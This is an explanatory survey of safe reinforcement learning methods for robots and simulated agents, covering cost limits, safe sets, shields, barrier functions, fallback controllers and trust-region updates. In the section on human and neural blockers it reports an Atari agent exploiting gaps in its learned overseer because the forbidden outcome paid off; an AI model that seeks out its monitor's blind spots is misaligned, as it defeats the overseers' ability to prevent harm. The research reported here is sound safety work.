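One modification bases the penalty per unit of harm on how far harm currently exceeds the limit, how fast that excess is changing, and how much excess has accumulated. The penalty can then rise sharply as soon as harm jumps and fall again when harm declines. Engineers call this method PID control and also use it in thermostats and cruise control.

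### Checking the limit at every update

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit as well as the last one. Each update works as follows:

1. The agent acts with its current policy, and the program records rewards and costs.
2. The program estimates how small changes to the policy would alter both totals.
3. It chooses the change with the largest predicted gain in reward among those that keep the predicted cost within d and the new policy close to the old one.
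4. It tests the change on the recorded data and shrinks it if the estimated cost is too high.
5. If no permitted change can bring the policy back within the limit, the program ignores reward and makes the change that reduces cost fastest.

CPO still puts a weight on expected harm, but it recalculates the weight at each update, so the weight does not have to build up through earlier violations. A rule called a trust region keeps the new policy close to the old one.

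The guarantee concerns the worst possible cost after an update. Let δ be the largest permitted average difference between the old and new policies, measured by a statistical distance called KL divergence. Let m be the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, if the agent takes one action from the new policy and then returns to the old one. The new policy satisfies

J_c(new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γm/(1 − γ)².

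Suppose each unsafe step has a cost of 1, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and d = 10. The bound is then about 10 + 1,400m. If the new action adds even a tenth of an unsafe step in some state, the bound is 150. But the total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so every policy satisfies the bound. Reducing the possible excess from 140 to 1 would require making δ about 20,000 times smaller, which would make learning extremely slow.

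The bound also assumes that the program knows the averages exactly, solves each update exactly and can find a change that meets the predicted limit. In practice, the program estimates the averages from samples and solves each update approximately. Achiam and colleagues describe a stricter update that would guarantee every policy stays within the limit, provided the first one does, but they reject it because its steps would be too small.

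The evidence that CPO works therefore comes mainly from simulations. CPO kept costs near the limit for a moving point, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid, while the Lagrangian method often overcorrected or undercorrected. In most of these comparisons, the cost also included the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state soon. This added margin almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors, and CPO came close to meeting the limit even without it.

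The same simulations show how hard it is to choose a fixed penalty by hand. With a penalty of 1, the four-legged robot accumulated enormous costs. With a penalty of 5, it avoided costs but never learned to earn any reward.

### Safety Gym and the cost of training

Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to study safe exploration, and in 2019 they released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for comparing methods. Its three robots are a point, a car and a four-legged machine called Doggo. Each robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box, and each task has two levels of difficulty, which makes 18 combinations. Running into a hazard counts as harm.

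In the original comparison, learners without a limit earned the most reward and caused the most harm. Lagrangian methods earned less reward but kept harm near the limit by the end of training, which CPO did less well. CPO's earlier success had evidently depended on easier tasks. The result made Lagrangian methods, which simply adjust a penalty for harm, attractive again despite their weakness early in training.

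OpenAI's announcement *Safety Gym* (2019) described the goal as algorithms that are safe even while they learn, such as a self-driving car that learns not to crash without ever crashing. The methods it compared could not do this, because their agents started with no knowledge of the hazards and had to run into some of them to learn to avoid them.

Safety Gym's cost rate covers the whole of training, so it includes this early harm. But *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many later benchmark studies compare only the reward and cost of the final policy. By that standard, the robot in the invented example does perfectly well, because its eight extra falls aren't counted.

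Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, make the total cost of all the policies used in training their main target. They also try to reduce the number of episodes with very high costs, which an average can hide. Their method, Sharpness-Aware Policy Optimization, changes how an existing learning program calculates its updates:

1. The program calculates the direction in which small changes to the network's weights would most improve the policy, counting both reward and cost.
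2. It takes a small trial step in the opposite direction, to a slightly worse policy.
3. It calculates the direction of improvement again from there.
4. It returns to the original weights and applies the new direction to them.

The update therefore allows for the policy being worse than it appears. Mani and colleagues work out the effect for a robot with a single kind of command, whose values follow a bell-shaped distribution around the usual one. A trial step of 0.1 standard deviations barely changes the update for a command one standard deviation from the usual value. For a command three standard deviations away, it makes the update about 30% larger if the command turns out badly and about 24% smaller if it turns out well. A rare harmful action thus influences the policy more than an equally rare successful one.

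SHAPO was added to several existing methods, including CPO, a Lagrangian method with PID control, and Sauté RL, which shows the agent how much of its cost budget remains. The tests covered two Safety Gym tasks and two walking tasks, with five training runs for each combination. SHAPO improved safety, reward or both in every task. Sauté RL already had the lowest cost rate on one of the Safety Gym tasks, and adding SHAPO lowered it further without reducing the reward.

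SHAPO also reduced the costs of the worst episodes more consistently than the original methods did. For the two-legged walker, however, the 95th percentile of cost per episode stayed near one fall, so at least about one episode in twenty still ended in a fall. The comparison may favour SHAPO somewhat, because Mani and colleagues tuned its two extra settings for these tasks but left the other methods at settings that earlier developers had optimised.

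In one task, SHAPO increased training time from 85 to 100 minutes. It helped little in a task where a simulated cheetah earns reward for running and cannot fail by falling. Training became unstable when the trial step was too large, and the method does not guarantee that any particular version will stay within the limit.

Even a learner that always stayed within its limit could do a lot of damage. Mani and colleagues set a limit of 10 units of harm per episode in Safety Gym and trained for 10 million steps. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, an agent that exactly met the limit from the start would accumulate 100,000 units during training. That is harmless in a simulator, but a real robot would be unlikely to survive 100,000 collisions.

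### What an average limit permits

Under a limit on average harm, many small accidents count the same as one disaster if their expected harm is equal. Suppose the limit is 0.1 per episode. One controller makes the robot stumble in 10% of episodes, with a harm of 1 each time. Another keeps the robot walking perfectly except in one episode in 1,000, when it wrecks the robot, with a harm of 100. Both controllers average 0.1 per episode, so both meet the limit.

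| | Frequent stumbles | Rare wreck |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per episode | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of a wreck within 1,000 episodes | 0 | 63% |
| Average cost of the worst 1% of episodes | 1 | 10 |

Both controllers meet the limit exactly. If the second earns slightly more reward, a program that correctly solves the constrained problem will choose it.

The learner may not detect the danger. If it estimates expected harm from batches of 50 episodes, each batch has a 95% chance of containing no wreck. The estimate is then zero, so a Lagrangian program lowers the penalty on harm, which favors riskier behavior. When a wreck does happen, the average harm for that batch is 2, or 20 times the limit, and the program raises the penalty sharply, but only after the robot has been destroyed.

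Setting the limit very low does not solve this. A designer could count a catastrophe as 1 unit of harm and everything else as 0. Without discounting, the limit is then a maximum probability of catastrophe per episode. As in the earlier example of a 10,000-episode run, this limit might have to be about one in a million. Showing with 95% confidence that a single policy meets it would take about three million episodes without a catastrophe, and each update produces a new policy to test.

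Discounting creates another loophole. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a fall at step 300 counts only about 5% as much as a fall at the first step. A robot can therefore lower its measured harm by falling later, even though the damage is the same.

A designer can limit the average harm over the worst 1% of episodes instead of over all episodes. A limit of 1 on this measure would allow the controller that stumbles and exclude the one that wrecks the robot. But the learner still has to see or predict the rare wreck to calculate the measure, and the limit still allows some bad episodes.

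If a single violation is unacceptable, the limit has to apply at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a robot arm whose motors must never exceed a certain torque (turning force), because exceeding it once could cause irreversible damage. Penalizing harm cannot enforce such a limit, so designers usually add a separate barrier that checks each action before the robot carries it out.

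## Safe sets, shields and fallback controllers

A barrier that checks each action has to intervene while the agent can still avoid harm. Forbidding only the harmful states is not enough, because when a car is about to touch a wall, no action will stop it in time.

### States from which an agent can stay safe

A car travelling at speed v with maximum braking b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. At 20 m/s with braking of 5 m/s², that is 40 m. If a wall is 30 m ahead, the car can no longer stop in time and will hit the wall at 10 m/s even under full braking.

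The viability kernel is the set of states from which some policy can keep the agent out of harmful states indefinitely. For the car, it contains every combination of speed and distance in which the distance is at least v²/(2b). At least one action from each state in the kernel keeps the agent inside it. No controller can guarantee safety once the agent is outside.

If the number of states is finite and the designer knows what each action can do, a program can compute the kernel:

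1. It starts with every state that is not itself harmful.
2. It removes each state in which every available action could lead out of the remaining set.
3. It repeats step 2 until a pass removes nothing.

In a toy example, a car has a top speed of three squares per step. At each step the driver can change the speed by one, and the car then moves as many squares as its speed. It crashes if it has too few free squares ahead.

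| Pass | States removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speed 2 with no free squares; speed 3 with none or one | Even braking causes a crash on the next step |
| 2 | Speed 3 with two free squares | Braking leads to speed 2 with no free squares, which pass 1 removed |
| 3 | None | The remaining states form the kernel |

The procedure becomes very strict when outcomes are random. If the brakes might fail at every step, any moving car could reach the wall, so only stationary cars remain in the kernel. Designers therefore usually accept a small probability of leaving the safe set.

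The kernel also differs from Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that their Mars rover be able to return. A rover stuck at the bottom of a crater is still in the kernel if it can stay there undamaged forever.

Computing the kernel quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. The angles and speeds of a robot's 12 joints make 24 variables, and with only ten values for each there are 10²⁴ states. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method for continuous systems, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. The classical form of this method works only for systems with few dimensions. Neural networks can extend it to larger systems, but the method still needs an accurate model.

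### Growing a safe set from tests

Without such a model, a designer can start from a few settings known to be safe and extend the set by testing. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, a method for doing this, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015).

Suppose a designer is tuning a robot's stride length x, and the robot stays upright if its stability score is at least 1. After each test, a statistical model gives every stride length a predicted score μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). The lower confidence bound is a cautious estimate of the score,

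l(x) = μ(x) − kσ(x),

where a larger k means more caution. The designer also supplies a smoothness constant L, the most that the score can change per centimetre of stride. A new stride length x′ joins the safe set if some x already in the set satisfies

l(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ 1.

Suppose the predicted score at 20 cm is 2.0 with an uncertainty of 0.25, and that k = 2 and L = 0.1. The lower bound is 1.5, so the score cannot drop below 1 within 5 cm of that stride, and every stride from 15 to 25 cm joins the safe set. If a test at 25 cm then gives a lower bound of 1.6, the set extends to 31 cm. SafeOpt tests the most uncertain of the stride lengths that might be the best or might enlarge the set.

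The guarantee can fail if L is set too low. If the score can actually change by 0.2 per centimetre, it could be as low as 0.5 at 25 cm, and the robot could fall during a test that the rule had approved. With a cautious L of 0.5, the rule would approve only strides within 1 cm of the first test. The rule also needs at least one stride known to be safe at the start.

SafeOpt also cannot cross a gap of unsafe settings. Suppose the robot falls at strides between 35 and 45 cm, but walks faster and stably at strides above 45 cm. To classify 46 cm as safe from a test at 34 cm, SafeOpt would need a lower bound of at least 2.2 at 34 cm. The score at 40 cm would then be at least 1.6, which contradicts the assumption that the robot falls there. The same argument applies to every pair of strides on opposite sides of the gap, so the method never reaches the faster gait. Sui and colleagues therefore guarantee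 only the best setting that the search can reach through safe ones.

The gap resembles a fitness valley. Populations in Avida could cross a valley because a few poor variants did no harm, but SafeOpt forbids testing even one. The designer could find a second safe starting point by trying long strides in a simulator or a harness. Adding a setting, such as how much the knees bend, might also open a safe route around the gap, but each added setting makes the search larger. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that methods of this type have worked on real machines, but only with a few parameters.

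A moving agent has to travel to each place it tests, and it may slip on the way. Shinde and colleagues approve a state only if it is safe, the agent can return from it to the starting set, and the agent can reach it without leaving the approved states. A flat spot beyond an icy ledge could pass the first check but fail the third, because a rover heading for it might skid over the edge. The method learns which places are dangerous but assumes the designer already knows the probabilities of slipping. It also needs a starting set in which the rover can always remain safe.

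### Shields and barrier functions

Once a designer has a safe set, a program can enforce it at every action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute a shield in advance from a safety rule and a model of how the environment can behave. The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or check the learner's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Neither version requires information about how to perform the task well.

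One of their examples is a water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Suppose the tank holds 100 litres, an open valve can raise the level by up to 2 litres per step, and the valve must stay in a new position for three steps. Opening the valve can therefore add 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield allows it to open only when the tank holds 94 litres or less.

The shield can fail if this model is wrong. If the pump can actually add 3 litres per step, opening the valve at 94 litres could bring the level to 103. The shield would allow this, and the tank would overflow.

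For systems that move continuously, engineers often use a control barrier function. This is a function h that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. The controller must choose actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. Well inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. At the edge, where h = 0, it may not fall at all.

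For the car, let D be the distance to the wall, so that h = D − v²/(2b). If u is the car's acceleration, with braking counted as negative, the inequality becomes

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

With a speed of 20 m/s, braking of 5 m/s² and α = 0.5 per second, the limits are as follows.

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 | 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 | 0 |
| 60 m | 20 | −2.5 m/s² |
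| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

If the learner's command is within the limit, the car carries it out unchanged. Otherwise the program substitutes the nearest permitted command. The car therefore starts to slow down well before it needs an emergency stop, and a smaller α makes it start earlier.

On a wet road, the brakes might slow the car at only 3 m/s², and it would need 67 m to stop. From 60 m away, it will hit the wall at more than 6 m/s even under full braking, yet the formula still gives h = 20. Setting b to 3 would protect the car on wet roads but make it brake unnecessarily early on dry ones. Shinde and colleagues note that even finding a valid barrier function can be hard for more complicated machines.

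### A person or a network that blocks actions

A person can often recognise a dangerous action without being able to write a model of it. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person oversaw agents learning to play Atari games. Whenever the person blocked an action, the software substituted a safe one and penalised the agent. After about four hours, a neural network called the blocker, trained on the person's decisions, took over the oversight.

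The scheme prevented every catastrophe in the simplest cases. In Pong, for example, the agent was forbidden to move its paddle to the bottom of the screen, and that move is easy to recognise.

The blocker failed in Road Runner, where the forbidden outcome was dying on the first level. Dying there was rewarding because the learner could then replay the level and collect the points again, and it found dangerous situations that the blocker missed. Oversight reduced deaths from about 5,000 per million frames to 100 per million.

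A blocker's average accuracy on recorded examples is a poor guide to its safety, because if the forbidden outcome earns reward, training pushes the learner towards the cases the blocker gets wrong. A more accurate blocker has fewer gaps, but the learner gets many more attempts to find one than the person had to close it.

Collecting the examples is slow when dangerous actions are rare. If the blocker needs 1,000 examples of dangerous actions and one action in 10,000 is dangerous, someone has to watch ten million actions, which takes about 278 hours at ten per second. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their version would need an infeasible amount of human labour in more complex environments. Blocking the accelerator also doesn't help when the car is already 30 m from the wall, so the overseer has to anticipate danger.

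### Falling back on a cautious policy

A fallback controller is a trusted policy that takes over when the learner is about to leave the safe set. It can be slow or clumsy as long as it is safe. Wendl and colleagues use one in their method, SOOPER, to keep each version of the learner within a limit on expected cost.

Before every action, the program adds up the discounted cost incurred so far in the episode, C. It then estimates the cost Q that would follow if the learner took its proposed action and the fallback controlled the robot from then on. The learner may act at step t only if

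C + γᵗQ < d.

The fallback acts when the cost already incurred plus γᵗQ exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is 10 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 4. If the learner proposes a gentle turn for which γᵗQ is 5, the total is 9 and the turn goes ahead. If it proposes a sharper turn for which γᵗQ is 7, the total is 11 and the fallback takes over.

The estimate Q is deliberately pessimistic. Several neural networks predict how the robot will move, and the program adds a penalty wherever their predictions differ. The fallback therefore takes over early in unfamiliar places. As the robot collects data, the predictions differ less, the penalty shrinks and the learner can go further before the fallback intervenes.

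The learner practises in the learned model. Each practice episode ends when the fallback would take over, and the learner receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback would earn from there. It therefore gains nothing by avoiding the fallback unless it can earn more reward itself. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect the data that will enlarge the safe set.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode's policy stays within the cost limit and the average shortfall from the best permitted policy shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes known smoothness constants, a model whose stated uncertainty covers the truth, and a fallback that meets the limit under every model the designer initially considers possible. The limit applies to expected cost, so it may permit a rare catastrophe. Wendl and colleagues leave guarantees about avoiding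 particular states to future work.

In tests of SOOPER on five simulated tasks, the fallback came from a simulator whose physics differed from the task's. SOOPER's measured cost stayed within the limit throughout training on all five tasks. Its reward was similar to or higher than that of every competing method that also met the limit.

The researchers then trained a remote-controlled race car, which received 60 commands per second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car's average reward rose to roughly twice the fallback's, while the measured cost stayed within the limit. This is better evidence than a simulation because the motors and sensors had real delays, but five repetitions on one car can't rule out rare failures.

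### Learning only from safe behaviour

A stricter approach never lets the learner act during training. In *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026), a separate behaviour policy collects all the data. This policy must stay in the safe set and vary its actions enough for the learner to find improvements, but it does not have to be good at the task.

The difficulty is that the data contain no accidents. As in the cliff example, an untried step over the edge can then look better than the steps the agent knows. Because Q-learning uses the highest estimate among the available actions, one such mistake can spread to other states. Lim and colleagues replace the maximum with

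λ ln Σₐ π_b(a) exp(Q(a)/λ).

Here π_b(a) is the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a, adjusted so that it is never zero, and λ sets how strongly the learner must stay close to that policy.

Suppose the behaviour policy takes one action 99% of the time, with an estimated value of 1. The other action has an adjusted probability of 1% and a mistaken value of 3. The ordinary maximum is 3. With λ = 1, the new formula gives 1.06, so the mistake has little effect. With λ = 0.1, it gives 2.54, so most of the protection is lost.

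The finished policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to π_b(a) exp(Q(a)/λ). In this example, it takes the untried action about 7% of the time if λ = 1 and almost always if λ = 0.1. Safe data collection therefore doesn't guarantee a safe policy, and the finished policy still needs testing or a shield.

Lim and colleagues tested the method on two small simulated tasks. In the first, an agent crosses a 4-by-4 grid with holes in the ice and earns a reward only at the goal. Both the new method and ordinary Q-learning outperformed the behaviour policy, but the new method learned faster and more steadily. This task only mildly tests the untried-action problem, because the estimated values of stepping into a hole stayed at zero, so those actions never looked attractive.

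The second task was to balance a pole on a cart, where a tilt of more than 9 degrees counted as unsafe. When the cart could only go left or right, the method reached the best possible performance, while most alternatives failed or were unstable. It did worse when the commands were continuous and the behaviour policy was a network trained on recorded safe runs. That network imitated the recorded behaviour imperfectly, and the resulting policy was too cautious to perform well.

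The guarantee that the agent never visits an unsafe state is thus an assumption about the behaviour policy. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the agent may have a small chance of visiting one. They also don't let a policy learned from recordings collect new data, because it could give some probability to actions that lead out of the safe set.

### What a weak fallback does

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner control a simulated robot while the robot is in a safe region, which contains all postures within a certain distance of standing upright. When the robot leaves this region, a fallback controller takes over until the robot is back inside or has fallen. The region starts small and grows during training.

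Such rescues distort learning. If a robot leans too far and the fallback saves it, an ordinary learning program may treat the fallback's movements as the learner's own choices. SafeExplorer leaves those movements out of the policy update but keeps their consequences in the return. It also trains the learner to imitate the fallback's actions, but only from successful rescues.

The researchers compared SafeExplorer with PPO, a common learning method with no fallback. They trained ten learners with each method on each of three simulated robots: the two-legged runner HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant, and a model of the four-legged Unitree Go1. SafeExplorer's fallback had learned by falling, so the table gives the reduction in falls both with and without the falls from that earlier training.

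| Robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Falls while training the fallback | Reduction without fallback training | Reduction with fallback training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 168 | 255 times | 21.3 times |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 17,723 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 5,469 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

The last column gives the fair comparison for a designer who starts without a safe policy and will train only one robot. If 40 training runs share a fallback, the reductions rise to 200-fold, 29-fold and 18-fold. A designer could also train the fallback in a simulator or a protective rig, where falls do less damage.

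SafeExplorer's final reward matched or exceeded PPO's on all three robots. CPO, which is designed to keep average harm within a limit at each update, had about as many falls as SafeExplorer on Ant but earned less than half the reward. On Go1, CPO had more falls than PPO.

Daneshmand and colleagues claim only to reduce falls. Ant's training would take about 111 hours in real time, so 866 falls would mean one about every eight minutes, which few real robots would survive.

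Ant's fallback was also the weakest of the three, and about 9% of its rescues ended in a fall. The researchers adapted two earlier methods of learning with a fallback, and on Ant both led to more than 50,000 falls, worse than having no fallback. The robot never learned to avoid states where the fallback often failed, and kept returning to them. SafeExplorer imitates only successful rescues, which seems to have prevented this. It learned the task in all ten runs, while versions without this rule did so in at most two.

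A weak fallback controller did badly on a fourth simulated robot, Walker2D. The researchers tested each fallback on 200 postures from which an uncontrolled robot would almost always fall, then used it in training.

| Share of test postures rescued | Average falls during training |
|---|---|
| 97% | 9,634 |
| No fallback | 37,954 |
| 72% | 120,080 |
| 58% | 115,608 |

A fallback that rescued 72% of doomed postures tripled the number of falls. It took over every time the robot left a small region, including many times when the robot might have recovered by itself. The learner also earned almost no reward with the two weaker fallbacks, so it hardly learned to walk. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend testing a fallback's rescue rate before any training begins, since the reward a fallback earned in its own training did not predict how well it would work.

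Even with the good fallback, the learner's reward was 25% lower than PPO's. It fell by more than half when the researchers switched the fallback off, because the robot had come to depend on being rescued.

A good fallback is also useless if it isn't triggered in time. In earlier runs on Walker2D, the program's measure of distance from the upright posture barely changed when the robot's height collapsed, so as the safe region grew, a robot could sink to the ground without leaving it. In 61% of the falls in those runs, the fallback had never taken over during the episode. The remedy was to measure each part of the posture by how close it was to a fall.

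### When the surroundings change

A safe set that was right when the designer computed it can become wrong as tyres wear, batteries weaken or floors get wet. SafeOpt treats every test as evidence about a fixed score, so its uncertainty keeps shrinking even if the earliest tests no longer describe the robot. SOOPER has a similar weakness in its theory, which keeps only the models that fit the uncertainty ranges from every episode so far and could therefore rule out the correct one after a change.

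A designer can allow for gradual change by making old tests count for less. Suppose the stability score in the stride example can drift by up to 0.05 per day. A stride x′ is then safe only if

l(x) − L|x − x′| − 0.05 × (days since the test) ≥ 1.

The test at 20 cm, with its lower bound of 1.5, was originally enough to include strides up to 5 cm away in the safe set. After eight days it is enough only for those within 1 cm, and after more than ten days it is not enough even for the 20 cm stride itself. The robot has to keep repeating tests just to maintain its safe set. If it waits too long, it has no approved stride left with which to resume testing.

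Another option is to compute safe sets in advance for a range of conditions and switch between them. Shinde and colleagues describe versions of reachability analysis that do this for disturbances of different sizes. The robot then has to estimate the current disturbance correctly and quickly. A car that switches to its wet-road limits only after it begins to skid may already be too close to the wall to avoid it.

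Sudden changes are harder because the agent may be outside the new safe set before it has any evidence of a change. A car 50 m from the wall at 20 m/s can stop in time on a dry road, but if it drives onto ice there, it no longer can. The designer can prevent this only by making the car always keep enough distance to stop on ice, which means driving slowly even on dry days.

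## Learning updates that ruin a working agent

A policy can also fail suddenly in unchanged surroundings because a learning update has altered it. One bad update can leave a robot that walked well unable to do so, and the experience it then collects may lack the information it needs to recover.

### Judging a new policy by the old one's experience

After each batch of experience, many learning programs work out which actions did better than usual and make those actions more likely. The advantage A(s, a) measures how much better than usual an action is. It is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, minus the expected return from following the current policy from s onward.

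Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, write the estimated return of a new policy as

L(new) = J(old) + Σₛ ρ_old(s) Σₐ π_new(a|s) A_old(s, a).

Here ρ_old(s) is how often the old policy visits state s, with later visits discounted. The formula for the true return is the same but uses the new policy's visits. The program has no data from the new policy yet, so its estimate doesn't account for the new policy taking the agent to different states.

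Suppose a robot's path along a ledge has two bends. Cutting a bend saves time worth 1 point, but a robot that cuts both falls off and loses 100 points. The old policy rarely cuts a bend, so it has never cut both. If a new policy cuts each bend with probability q, the estimated gain is 2q, but the true gain is 2q − 100q².

| Chance of cutting each bend | Estimated gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
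| 2% | 0.04 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 100% | 2 | −98 |

The estimate accounts for the new policy's first departure from the old one, but not for a second departure that follows from the first. Its error therefore grows with the square of the change in policy, while the estimated gain grows only in proportion to the change. A small enough step in a promising direction improves the policy, but a large one can be disastrous.

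After a bad update, an agent that learns from its own actions collects its next data with the damaged policy. If a walking robot now falls at its first step, for example, the next batch contains only falls and has little information about walking. When a network learns from a fixed set of examples, a bad update doesn't change the examples, so the next update can correct it.

### How widely returns vary after one update

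In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) measured how much difference a single update can make. They took 600 policies for simulated robots from training runs of three common learning algorithms (TD3, SAC and PPO). They made 1,000 copies of each policy, updated each copy once with a different random batch of data, and ran it for 1,000 time steps. The simulated physics had no randomness and every test began in the same posture, so any difference in return came from the update.

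Policies with the same average return differed greatly in how fragile they were. For many, some updates cut the return to less than half its most common value, and for the worst, about 10% of updates did this. If every policy in a run were that fragile, the chance of at least one such drop within 20 updates would be 88%. One policy for a hopping robot used a curved gait that was sometimes faster but often failed after an update. Another policy, with about the same return, hopped upright and stayed stable.

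Rahn and colleagues compared pairs of policies made from the same parent. Both policies in a pair earned reward at almost the same rate until one made a sudden misstep, so the failing policies had not become worse at walking in general. The misstep ended the episode in one task, and in another it left the robot stuck in a posture that earned little reward, though the robot sometimes recovered.

Rahn and colleagues mixed the weights of two policies from the same run in varying proportions and found almost no drop in return, even when the policies were at least 100,000 updates apart. When the policies came from different runs, some of the mixtures usually had very low return. The fragile policies in a run therefore seem to be connected to stable ones by paths of high return, much like the image classifiers joined by paths of low loss, but ordinary training does not necessarily move towards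 the stable ones.

The learning method also affects how fragile an agent is. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) added random changes to the weights of trained policies until they could no longer do their tasks. Policies trained with evolution strategies, which try many randomly altered copies of a network and move towards the better ones, tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO's policies did, depending on the threshold for failure. One likely reason is that evolution strategies favour policies that still work when their weights are slightly altered.

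### Limits on the size of an update

Schulman and colleagues proved how far a program can trust its estimate. If D is the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any state, then

J(new) ≥ L(new) − C × D, with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. Always choosing the policy that maximizes the right-hand side would never make the agent worse, because keeping the old policy is always an option and has a penalty of zero.

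The guarantee requires very small updates. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 39,600, so an estimated gain of 0.1 is certain to be an improvement only if the divergence is below about 2.5 millionths. A robot that chooses between two actions with equal probability could then raise the probability of one of them from 50% to no more than about 50.1%. At this pace, raising the probability of the better action to 90% would take more than 400 updates, each with a fresh batch of experience.

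Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a trust region, which limits the average divergence over the states the old policy visits to a fixed value, 0.01 in all their experiments. With this limit, the robot in the example could go from 50% to about 57% in one update and reach 90% in about seven.

This method, TRPO, trained simulated robots to swim, hop and walk. A comparable method with a fixed penalty in place of the limit never produced a hopping or walking gait that moved forward. The researchers could enforce the limit in every state for just one task, balancing a pole on a cart. There, the stricter version learned only somewhat more slowly than TRPO.

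Limiting the average divergence between the old and new policies still allows large changes in rare states. If one state in 1,000 is the top of a staircase, the divergence there can reach 10 while the average stays at 0.01. With a divergence of 10, an action that the old policy took on every visit could be one that the new policy takes only once in 22,000 visits.

*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) shows that limiting the average divergence to δ still bounds the worst possible loss, and Achiam and colleagues rely on the same result for Constrained Policy Optimization. At the settings in the earlier cost example, though, this bound is also too loose to rule out any outcome.

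PPO, the most widely used successor, has no explicit limit on divergence. It calculates the ratio

r = π_new(a|s)/π_old(a|s)

for each action in the batch and stops rewarding changes that take the ratio too far from 1. With a clipping range of 0.2, an action that did better than usual and had a probability of 10% gets no further push from its own data once its probability reaches 12%. This takes much less computation than TRPO and lets the program reuse each batch for several updates.

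The clipping removes the incentive to move the policy further from the old one, but it doesn't pull the policy back. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) points out that the divergence between the two policies can therefore grow without bound, and adds a penalty that applies only once the policy is outside the trust region.

### Policy collapse

A policy collapses when its performance drops and more training does not restore it. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) observed this with PPO in three of six Atari games and three of four simulated robot tasks. The collapse came sooner when PPO made more passes over each batch of experience.

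Well before the score fell, the signals entering the network's last hidden layer began to grow steadily, and the layer's units gradually stopped responding to differences between states. Eventually nearly all the units were inactive. The network then gave the same, almost uniform, action probabilities in every state, so the agent acted nearly at random.

Clipping, which is meant to prevent such large changes, failed here because it limits each state's probabilities only through that state's own data. That works if an update for one state has little effect on others. Moalla and colleagues use a small model to show why this assumption fails when the hidden layer has collapsed.

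Suppose only one hidden unit still works, and it outputs 1 in state x and 3 in state y. The policy starts with a 50% probability of a good action in both states, so a clipping range of 0.2 should stop the increase at 60%. But both states share the output weight that the updates change, so the data from x keep increasing it after the probability in y has passed 60% and the data from y no longer contribute. When the probability in x reaches 60%, the probability in y is already 77%.

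The damaged network is also hard to retrain. Moalla and colleagues tested how well copies of the network saved at different times could fit a new set of random targets, and found that this ability dropped sharply around the collapse.

Their remedy extends the trust region into the network by penalising the squared change since the last batch in the signals entering the hidden layers. With this penalty, no run collapsed on two of the Atari games where collapse had occurred. Clearing the optimiser's memory of earlier gradients after each batch also kept the hidden layer healthier, but did not reliably prevent collapse. The networks in these experiments were small and lacked the normalisation layers common in larger ones, so the results may not carry over to language models.

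### Tests before a new policy takes over

A designer can also let the program propose any update and test the result before the agent uses it. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh described such a test in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015). The program sets aside some episodes recorded under the old policy and uses them to estimate the new policy's return. It weights each episode by the product of the ratios π_new/π_old over all its actions, so that behaviour typical of the new policy counts for more. It accepts the new policy only if a high-confidence lower bound on that policy's return is at least as high as a required level, such as the old policy's return.

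Suppose the old policy's return is 10, and the weighted episodes give the new one an average of 11 with a standard deviation of 12. With 100 episodes, an approximate 95% lower bound is 11 − 1.645 × 12/√100 = 9.0, so the robot keeps its old policy. With 400 episodes, the bound is just over 10 and the new policy passes. The test's drawback is that the robot keeps using an inferior policy until there is enough evidence to switch.

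The test becomes impractical when the two policies differ a lot. If the new policy makes every action in a 100-step episode 5% more likely, that episode gets a weight of 1.05^100, or about 131, and a few such episodes dominate the average. Repeated testing also weakens the guarantee. If the program tests 20 new policies that are just below the required level, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%.

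SPIBB, the algorithm introduced in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019), counts how often each action occurs in each state of the recorded data. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy keeps the old policy's probability for that action, and SPIBB optimizes only the probabilities of the other actions.

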